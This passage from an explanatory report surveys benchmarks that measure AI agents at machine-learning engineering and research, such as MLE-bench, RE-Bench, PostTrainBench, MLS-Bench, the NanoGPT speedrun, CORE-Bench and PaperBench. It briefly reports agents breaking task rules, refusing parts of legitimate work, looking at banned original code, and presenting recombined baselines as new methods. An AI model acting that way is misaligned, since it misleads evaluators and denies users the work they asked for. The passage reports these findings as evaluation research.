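where Qᵢ is the branch's average reward, Nᵢ is how often the harness has visited it, and N is how often it has visited the branch's parent. The second term is larger for branches it has rarely tried, and c sets how much this counts.

Suppose the parent has 20 visits. Branch A has 15 visits and an average reward of 1.4, and branch B has five and an average of 1.1. With c = 1, A scores 1.85 and B scores 1.88, so the harness tries B despite its lower average. With c = 0.5, A scores 1.63 and B scores 1.49, so the harness tries A. MLEvolve lowers c over time, so it explores widely at first and later concentrates on branches with high average rewards. Over time, it also jumps more often to one of the best scripts anywhere in the tree.

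When a branch stops improving, MLEvolve shows the language model good scripts from other branches. It also keeps a memory of what worked and what failed, and starts with a library of suitable models for each type of problem. To test these parts, Du, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time on MLE-bench Lite. The full system won medals in 18 of the 22 competitions. It won 15 without the new search method, and 15 without the memory and library. The difference of three competitions suggests that both help, but it's too small to show how much each contributes.

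*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) organises the search in rounds. Several agents work in parallel, each testing a different idea, and the system sorts their results into findings to build on, check or avoid in the next round.

All of these methods need a score after every run, so they suit verifiable tasks like these.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives results on all 75 competitions.

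| Agent | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview (2024) | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| AIBuildAI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1% | 25.8% |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 45.3% |
| Praxist | 80.0% | 65.3% |

MLEvolve reached its 65.3% in 12 hours, which Du, Yan and colleagues stress is half the standard time. But they used an H200, a far faster GPU than the A10 in the original set-up, so their agent may well have used more computation in total. It won medals in 80.3% of the easy competitions and 46.7% of the hardest.

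The last two rows come from Sapient Intelligence, the company that developed Praxist. Praxist won only five more medals than Claude Code, but 15 more golds. Its language model cost about $41 per competition, compared with about $512 for Claude Code. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, scored higher than MLEvolve, which suggests that strong models depend less on a specialised harness than GPT-4o did. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the comparison.

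It's unclear which agent holds the record on *MLE-bench*. Du, Yan and colleagues claim that MLEvolve has the best result of all existing methods, but their comparison table doesn't include Disarray, an agent that Steel.dev's third-party registry credits with 77.78%. The registry isn't very reliable, though, since its *MLE-bench* page also gives the top score as about 17%.

The official leaderboard can't settle the matter, because it no longer accepts new entries. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that concerns about fairness were one reason. Some harnesses search the web while they work and could find the winning write-up for the competition they are attempting. Others start with advice that their developers collected from Kaggle and similar sites. Jin and colleagues say that MLEvolve's developers, for example, don't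 report whether they excluded the test competitions from this material.

Excluding the test competitions by name wouldn't be enough to keep their solutions from an agent. For example, a gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle reuses code from the winning solution to the first, so an agent tested on the first could find that code in material about the second.

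Jin and colleagues then measured how much advice helps when it can't leak the answer. They tested their agent on 12 competitions and drew advice only from 148 others that the 12 could not have influenced. The advice raised the agent's average normalised score by 123.9%, and when the agent could look it up as needed, it did better on all 12 competitions. Legitimate advice can therefore greatly improve scores, so a high score from a harness with a library isn't proof of a leak. But outsiders can't easily tell whether such a score came from legitimate advice or a leak.

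Scores on MLE-bench Lite are just as hard to compare. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, averaged 66.6% over three 24-hour trials in the company's own tests and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro. MLEvolve scored 80.3% on the same 22 competitions using the preview version of that Gemini model. Much of the gap probably comes from the harness, and some may come from the hardware.

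Medals can also exaggerate small differences. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the MLEvolver harness (a different system from MLEvolve) won medals in 16 of the 22 Lite competitions, compared with 14 for OpenEvolve and 13 for AIDE. But on a continuous measure of performance, MLEvolver was only 1.4% ahead of AIDE, and OpenEvolve came last despite winning one more medal than AIDE. When many submissions score close to a medal threshold, a tiny improvement can change the medal count a lot.

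### What a medal shows

A medal is good evidence that an agent can do substantial engineering by itself. To win one, the agent has to prepare the data, get long training runs to finish, work out why a model performs badly and choose which version to submit. These are also everyday tasks in AI research.

In a Kaggle competition, someone has already decided what is worth predicting, collected and cleaned the data, and picked a metric before the agent starts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may not even have a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the work.

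The human scores used for comparison are also out of date. One Lite competition asks for a classifier that tells dogs from cats. An agent today can start from a much better pretrained image model than any the original entrants could download, so a medal there doesn't mean it would beat the same people now. The entrants did have more time, though, often working for weeks or months.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now win medals in well over half of the competitions, but they failed both of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. These failures count against treating a high medal rate as a sign of research ability, though two are too few to refute the prediction, especially since "many" is vague.

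### Training from scratch

MLAgentBench (2023), which came before MLE-bench, has 13 tasks. It supplies a simple solution for each and counts how often an agent improves on it by at least 10%. MLGym (2025) uses a reinforcement learning interface, in which the environment returns a result after every action, so researchers can train agents on its tasks as well as test them. MLE-Dojo (2025) has more than 200 tasks and lets an agent run and revise its solutions interactively.

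*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) bars pretrained models from six of its seven tasks, because an agent that downloads a strong model may know little about how to train one. The name stands for one graphics card and seven research challenges, which include modelling Shakespeare's text, classifying small images and predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV. The agent has no internet access. It gets a working but mediocre training script and has 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 GPU to get better results. Only the task of labelling every pixel in an image allows pretrained models, because training a good one from scratch would take too long.

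Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each task in April 2026, for 245 runs. The leading proprietary models did better than the open ones. Some agents broke the rules or refused parts of the work.

The overall score is the average percentage improvement over the starting scripts, which gives some tasks far more weight than others. The starting script for predicting types of forest cover is 80.6% accurate, so even a perfect classifier would improve on it by only 24%. The script for small images is 34.3% accurate, so doubling its accuracy would count as a 100% improvement. Four of the seven tasks also use validation data for the final score. If an agent has used that data to choose between its models, its score will be a little too high.

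### Repairing and maintaining real projects

Agents working on Kaggle tasks usually write one script, whereas engineers mostly modify projects with many files that other people wrote. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such projects. One LLM agent plants bugs in a working project, anywhere from the data loading to the evaluation code, and the system checks which ones make the results worse. Another agent then gets the broken project and an unrestricted terminal, but no clean copy or list of bugs.

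The 88 tasks use projects for the 22 Lite competitions, each at four levels of difficulty. The best solve rate among 14 models fell from 95% with one bug to 9% at the hardest level, which has about 50 bugs per task.

A drop this large can happen even if the individual bugs are no harder for agents to fix. If an agent has a 95% chance of fixing each bug, independently of the others, its chance of fixing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real bugs interact, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that the hardest level may mainly test whether an agent can do something fairly easy 50 times without a mistake. That ability is useful in long projects, though real projects rarely have 50 bugs introduced at once.

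Wu and colleagues can raise the difficulty whenever models improve, which should delay saturation. They also built an index that predicts difficulty from the structure of the code, mainly the size of the necessary fix. It accounts for 95% of the variation in average solve rates across eight coding benchmarks. The index has four adjustable numbers, so it could easily fit eight benchmarks. But when they predicted each benchmark from the other seven, the average error was still only about five percentage points.

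Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *MLOps-Bench* to test how well agents keep machine-learning systems running once people depend on them. Its 212 tasks come from 31 public projects. An agent might have to reject malformed data, record how a model was trained, or raise an alert when predictions start to drift. For each task, the researchers generated a correct solution and a plausible but faulty one, such as a release check that never fails. They kept the task only if its tests could tell the two apart.

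Twenty-five of the tasks were used for development, and six agents were evaluated on the other 187. The best agent solved 31.2% of the tasks and passed 68.7% of the tests. Some of this gap arises because a task has about seven tests, and an agent presumably has to pass all of them to solve it.

The larger reason is that many of the tests are easy to pass. Each task has, on average, three tests that check the new behaviour and four that check that the agent hasn't broken existing behaviour. Tests of the second kind should pass before the agent changes any code. They make up 736 of the 1,299 tests in the evaluation, so an agent that did nothing would pass about 57% of the tests and solve no tasks.

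Now imagine an agent that solves 31.2% of the tasks completely and doesn't touch the rest. If the tests of new behaviour all fail on an untouched project, it would pass

0.312 + 0.688 × 0.567 ≈ 0.70,

or 70% of the tests, which is slightly more than the best agent really did. Tran and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that agents often make partial progress. They may be right, since an agent could gain on some new tests and lose as many old ones. But an agent that made no partial progress at all would have produced almost the same two numbers.

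## Research-engineering tasks and training speedruns with a fixed metric

Kaggle's human scores are old and come from people who worked under different conditions from the agents. RE-Bench removes most of these differences by giving human experts and agents the same seven problems, starting code and kind of machine. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, published it in November 2024.

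### Experts and agents on the same clock

Each RE-Bench problem is a research-engineering task, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does, writing a faster GPU program for a single calculation, or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR gives participants a working but mediocre starting solution and withholds a strong reference solution. It normalises scores as in the classifier task, but with the reference solution at 1 instead of the human average. A result s scores (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀), where s₀ is the starting solution's result and s₁ is the reference solution's.

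For problems about speed, s is the logarithm of the running time. Suppose the starting script takes 300 seconds, the reference takes 75, and an agent cuts the time to 150. The agent has halved the time once and the reference halved it twice, so the agent scores 0.5. If s were the time in seconds, the agent would score 150/225, or 0.67. A script that runs in under 75 seconds scores more than 1.

61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference. The agents ran on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours are a total over several separate attempts,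 of which only the best counts.

METR later proposed an "apple-picking model" to explain this kind of reversal. If agents can find only certain types of improvement, they will find those quickly and then run out, while people keep finding others. The model would also explain why someone who gets a good result from an agent for $1,000 can't double the gain by paying for a second run, which would mostly pursue the same improvements.

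The eight-hour crossing point is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026. METR later combined RE-Bench with other task sets to estimate time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate), and newer models' results on RE-Bench problems usually go into that estimate. In 2026 METR still thought that agents were generally ahead on small budgets and people on large ones. It has since measured the crossing point for newer models on a different problem, in dollars.

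### Post-training a small language model

A base language model, trained only to predict text, is bad at following instructions. Developers fix this through post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers and often from rewards for correct ones. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has an agent carry out this entire stage.

The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven target benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming, function calling (writing a correct request to a software tool), creative writing and health advice. A full evaluation therefore takes 28 runs. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit someone else's model. An LLM judge checks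 for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to program. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours with only 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down the missing configuration file that the trained model needed to load, and used its remaining time for another round of training. The model went from solving none of the programming problems to solving 37%, and the agent's API bill was $4.62.

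The overall score is a weighted average, with weights proportional to

wᵢ = 1/(official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ),

where the official score on benchmark i belongs to the versions that the base models' own developers post-trained. A point on competition mathematics, where official post-training gains about 27 points, counts three times as much as a point on function calling, where it gains about 83. These weights have a convenient consequence. If the base models' average is set to 0 and the official models' average to 1, as in RE-Bench, an agent's normalised score is exactly the average share of the gap that it closes on the seven benchmarks.

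The table combines Rank and colleagues' March 2026 results with newer ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system built for this kind of task.

| System | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models shown worked examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
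| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 | 100% |

The two sets of results seem comparable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 22 in both and GPT-5.4 scores 20.2 in one and 19.0 in the other.

Early gains are easier than they look because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they average 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, closes 24% of the gap. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach roughly 30 points without much difficulty by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, and thought getting close to 50 would require more advanced methods. The newest agents have passed 30.

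The agents' results varied widely across benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat the official ones on function calling, by 94% to 85%, but closed only about a fifth of the gap on competition mathematics. The comparison also favors the agents in one respect, because Google post-trained Gemma to be useful for many things at once, whereas an agent's version only has to do well on one benchmark. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the final score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That fairly describes the agent, which has to handle seven different targets, but no single model it trains has to be broadly competent.

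The agents can also run the evaluation script while they work, so choosing between versions can inflate their scores a little, as in 1GC-7RC.

Agents rarely tried different kinds of training. In the March runs, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. Many agents also stopped long before their ten hours were up. TrainExplorer tries to broaden the methods agents use by giving them a library drawn from more than 300 papers. It lets them change only one component per experiment, so they can tell which change helped. With the same GLM-5.2 model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and Claude Code scored 31.7, so the harness contributes substantially to the top agent score in the table.

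### Changing one part of a method

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by carefully applying known techniques. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can come up with better ones, so it is designed to block every other way of raising the score.

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas, from robotics to language-model training. In each task, the agent gets an existing system and can edit one component, such as an optimiser (the rule that updates a model's weights during training). It can't change the evaluation code or the shared training settings, and when the component is part of the model, the model's size is limited. To decide how much code the agent could edit, Lyu and colleagues reimplemented at least three published methods within the editable code and checked that each reproduced its published performance. If a method didn't fit or its performance didn't reproduce,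 they revised the task.

These published methods are also the human baselines. The worst of them scores 0 on each metric and the best scores 0.5. For a metric with a maximum possible value, the score for a result x is

((x − worst)/(maximum − worst))^γ,

with γ chosen so that the best baseline gets 0.5. Suppose the worst baseline is 60% accurate, the best is 90%, and the maximum is 100%. Then γ is about 2.41. An agent with 80% accuracy scores 0.19, and one with 95% scores 0.72.

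Every task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean over them, so a very low score in one setting sharply reduces the total. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 gets 0.26, although its ordinary average is 0.42.

In the main experiment, the agent can take up to 20 actions, including three tests, and cannot search the web. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the full benchmark.

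| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human baseline | | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because the best method overall often loses to another baseline on some metric or setting. The agents start with the complete code for every baseline, so an agent that resubmitted the best one would score about 42.6. The instructions ask for a new method, and the agents' new methods were on average worse than the baselines they were given.

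Agents beat the human figure in some areas, which the averages hide. Opus 4.6 did so in robotics and in optimisation and theory, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so narrowly in three areas. The agents were also allowed only three tests, while people probably spent months on the baselines. These results are from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the comparison between agents and people may already have changed.

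Agents generally scored lower when they had more freedom in how to use their test compute. For five tasks on training language models, Lyu and colleagues replaced the first two of the three full-size tests with an equivalent compute budget, which the agent could divide as it liked among up to 20 smaller tests on models with 51 to 345 million parameters. This is much closer to how researchers work, since they don't try every idea at full scale. Only GPT-5.4 improved. Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively and still did worse.

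Longer searches caused a different problem. When Lyu and colleagues let an evolutionary search see two of a task's three settings, the scores on those two held steady or improved while the score on the hidden one fell. Much of the apparent progress was adaptation to the two visible settings. Human experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new.

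The full benchmark takes about 705 hours to run on an H100, so there is also a 30-task version, MLS-Bench-Lite, which takes 99 hours. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes critics trained to assess an agent's ideas and uses MLS-Bench-Lite for evaluation. Some of its tasks also supplied the critics' training data, so a gain on those tasks is weaker evidence of a general ability.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

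In a speedrun, the quality of the model is fixed and people compete to reach it faster. The best-known one, based on a small open-source program called NanoGPT, began in May 2024. Participants train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on, falls to 3.28. Each record's code is public and the next contributor builds on it. Similar contests exist for other models, such as classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 images.

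In April 2026, METR reviewed the 77 records up to March of that year, over which 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR classified each record by how original and difficult its idea was. The total speed-up is the product of a factor of about 6.7 from techniques imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 from ideas invented for the speedrun. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, by which time contributors had used up most of the existing techniques they could borrow.

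Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the model's attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderate in depth. It acknowledges that this result is weak, because four human records picked at random from the same period would look much the same.

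### The expenditure horizon

The record history doesn't say what the agents' contributions cost. In July 2026, METR ran agents on the speedrun itself and compared their progress with that of people, dollar for dollar. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon on an optimisation problem as the dollar value at which the agent's improvement to the goal metric equals the improvement by a human with the same budget. If A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human's, the horizon is the value of x at which

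A(x) = H(x).

Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is.

To estimate H, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record. The model's estimates were too low for those six, so METR corrected its estimates upwards, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. So H(x) is roughly x/2,500 per cent.

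Six models then started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, and they had access to 32 H100s. METR ran more than 40 retests of every solution that a model claimed was an improvement. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, and at METR's rate, $3,300 of human work produces a speed-up of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, equivalent to a speed-up of about 0.9%.

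By the end of their runs, these two agents had made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human records. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked some of the ideas, particularly GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some rejected changes fitted the 3.28 target so closely that they would be useless elsewhere.

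The horizon depends heavily on the human rate, as METR shows by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. At the lowest rate, the ranking of the two models also reverses. The $14,400 exceeds METR's cap on a single run, so using it presumably means assuming that the agent would have found nothing more with the extra money.

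The comparison is probably slightly unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, which used a harness that METR considers inefficient. The human rate excludes computing costs, although the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. It also excludes about 500 hours that one of them spent thinking and chatting about ideas over a year. Counting either would raise the human cost and lengthen the agents' horizons. It would not change the agents' 1.5% speed-up, which is small compared with the 57% cut in training time that people had made since early 2025.

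If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross, so the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR would then describe agents by the cost of each 1%, as it now does for people.

### Eighteen models on the optimiser track

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI training company Prime Intellect, covers far more runs, with 153 across 18 models. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted about eight days. The study used another NanoGPT track, which counts training steps instead of time and limits contributors mostly to improving the optimiser. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

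To set a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times, with random seeds it couldn't change, and get an average loss below the target by a safety margin. The table shows some of the results, scaled to the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
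| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The last two columns need to be read together because Fable 5's best run, which far outperformed Opus 5's, also lasted three times as long. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. The results are also each model's best, not averages, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for noise to explain.

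According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models found the same good ideas but differed in how they ran experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Strong ones repeated borderline tests, retried old failures when the recipe changed, and removed earlier improvements that no longer helped. Some noticed that even two runs with the same seed differ slightly, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is smaller than the variation between seeds, so they could detect smaller gains for the same money by comparing recipes on a shared seed. A step count alone wouldn't reveal this experimental skill. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

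Opus 4.8 took part in both studies. It cut the number of steps by 8.3% in Prime Intellect's study, but cut training time by only about 1.5% in METR's. These measures can differ because a more complicated optimiser can need fewer steps but take longer over each. The starting points probably matter more. Prime Intellect's agents began from a tuned baseline with at least 690 steps of known room for improvement, while METR's began from code that dozens of people had spent almost two years speeding up.

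The same issue arises with a task that Anthropic uses to test its own models. The model gets code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and has to make it run faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the starting code stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models got much better at the task. But the size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the records that METR rated shallow or moderate were enough for a 21-fold speed-up, and they included changes such as moving to a newly released software library.

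Making the code run 52 times as fast would speed up research as a whole by less than that. If the code accounts for 10% of the time a project takes, the project would still take 0.9 + 0.1/52, or about 90%, of its original time.

### Close to real work, and easy to report selectively

Even so, these tasks are much closer than Kaggle competitions to the work AI companies do. Muon, an optimiser that one contributor introduced in the third NanoGPT record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both full-scale commercial models. The speedrun's records cover model architecture, attention, optimisers, GPU programming and the division of work between processors, all of which also matter in large training runs. Every major developer also post-trains its models.

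The biggest difference between speedruns and real training is scale. A trick that saves a second on a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains have come from ideas that help more as models grow, and those are hard to identify in a two-minute training run. Prime Intellect also isn't convinced that methods from its own speedrun would be used in real training.

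Successes reported one at a time can also give an exaggerated impression of agents. The NanoGPT history contains only attempts that worked. The people METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one had spent about 20 of the 25 hours behind a record that way. Agents presumably fail a lot too, but none of the four agent records comes with the number of failed attempts, the computing bill or how much the human co-author steered. Suppose an agent costs $10,000 per run and sets a record once in 50 runs. Its developer can truthfully announce a new record, and readers will probably assume it cost $10,000 rather than $500,000.

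Noise can also make gains look larger than they are. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If every variant were only as fast as the original and each measurement had a random error of 0.3%, the best would still look about 0.9% faster, nearly as large as the gain GPT-5.5 really made. Only new measurements can separate a real gain from this effect.

Claims from AI companies are even harder to check. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and risks doesn't mention this. They also list an earlier Prime Intellect experiment in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. None of the 153 runs of August 2026, which had no internet access, reached the human record.

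## Benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce published papers

Reproduction benchmarks give an agent a published paper and require it to obtain the reported results using the paper's method, whereas an agent in a speedrun or a Kaggle competition can use almost any method that improves the score.

Researchers use "reproduction" to mean either rerunning a paper's released code or rebuilding the work from its text. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method gives an image classifier 84% accuracy. An agent with the code can rerun it by installing the right software versions, finding the training script and starting it. If the agent has only the text, it must write a program from a few pages of prose and equations, guess any settings the paper leaves out, and find its own mistakes if it gets only 71% accuracy.

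### Rerunning released code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the first job. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code and data as ready-to-run packages. The team kept a package only if its code ran in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command, gave nearly the same results each time, and worked when they tried it. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them.

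Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At Medium, it gets instructions and a file that recreates the software environment. At Hard, it gets the code, the data and a README file, so it has to install the libraries and work out which command runs the code.

The agent then answers questions about the results, such as a model's test accuracy or a value in a plot, and passes only if every answer is right. Because some programs give slightly different results each time, Siegel and colleagues ran each package three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. The standard formula for three runs is

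mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation. If the three runs gave accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, s is one point and any answer from about 76% to 86% passes. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary. For the others s is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single number.

### From 21% to 95%

In 2024, the best agent solved 21.5% of the Hard tasks. It used GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a harness that Siegel and colleagues had adapted to the benchmark. Agents often kept reinstalling the same library until they reached the cost limit.

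In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 95% on CORE-Bench and explained the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table shows each step of the increase, with exact scores from the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Agent | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in CORE-Agent (2024) | 21.5% | |
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent | 42.2% | +20.7 |
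| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| The same run after manual regrading | 95.5% | +17.7 |

By this count, the newer model accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise, the harness for about half, and the grading for the rest. But the first step changed the agent's software as well as the model. The 2024 version of CORE-Agent extended a program called AutoGPT, while the later version used a different software library.

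The harness step is also hard to credit to the harness alone, as the results for the previous model, Opus 4.1, show.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Replacing either the model or the harness alone lowered the score of Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent by four tasks out of 45, while replacing both raised it by twelve, to 77.8%. These are single runs, so a difference of four tasks could be noise, but a gain of twelve is too large for that. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hold stronger models back.

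The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers partly because of the prediction intervals. When the three manual runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 35 out of 45 to 42 out of 44. The post doesn't explain why the gain was seven tasks rather than eight.

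The leaderboard marks only this run as manually regraded, so the 95.5% and the older scores come from different grading rules. Regrading would probably have changed the 2024 score little, since Kapoor says that many grading errors appear only with capable agents, which sometimes reach a correct answer by an unexpected route. It could have changed the score of Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent more. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later released a corrected set of 39 tasks in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), on which Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. The gap between the harnesses shrank from 16 tasks to three, so much of the original gap may have come from flawed tasks or details of the set-up.

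### After saturation

The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, fixes 15 errors and deals with 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Agents still saturated it, with the best scoring 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 tasks drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics, and two of the 12 agents they tested solved all of them. This is some evidence that CORE-Bench scores predict performance in other fields, though only at rerunning code.

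They also measured whether agents help people do this work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, including papers that nobody had confirmed to be reproducible. Working alone took them 2.11 times as long as working with GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit, so the true speed-up is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the initial set-up. However, the researchers had no independent answers for checking whether the reproductions were correct.

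Even on these tasks, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a failure and fixed it directly, but only 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where both approaches occurred, so it doesn't seem to arise mainly from agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

### Rebuilding from the text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to write all the code for reproducing a paper. It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from the people who wrote it. It may browse the web but may not look at the original code or other replications. Agents broke this rule in 10 of 646 runs, and those runs scored zero.

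The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The benchmark copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so the agent can't pass off hand-typed numbers as results.

A grader then compares the submission with a rubric that the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's main contributions, and each branch splits into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have a total of 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves. Each rubric took weeks to write with one of the paper's authors.

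Each leaf is one of three kinds. A code leaf passes if the program appears to implement a requirement correctly, an execution leaf if a particular experiment ran, and a result leaf if the output matches a finding in the paper. Starace and colleagues graded code and execution as well as results so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

### A small rubric, worked through

Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every branch above it gets the weighted average of its children,

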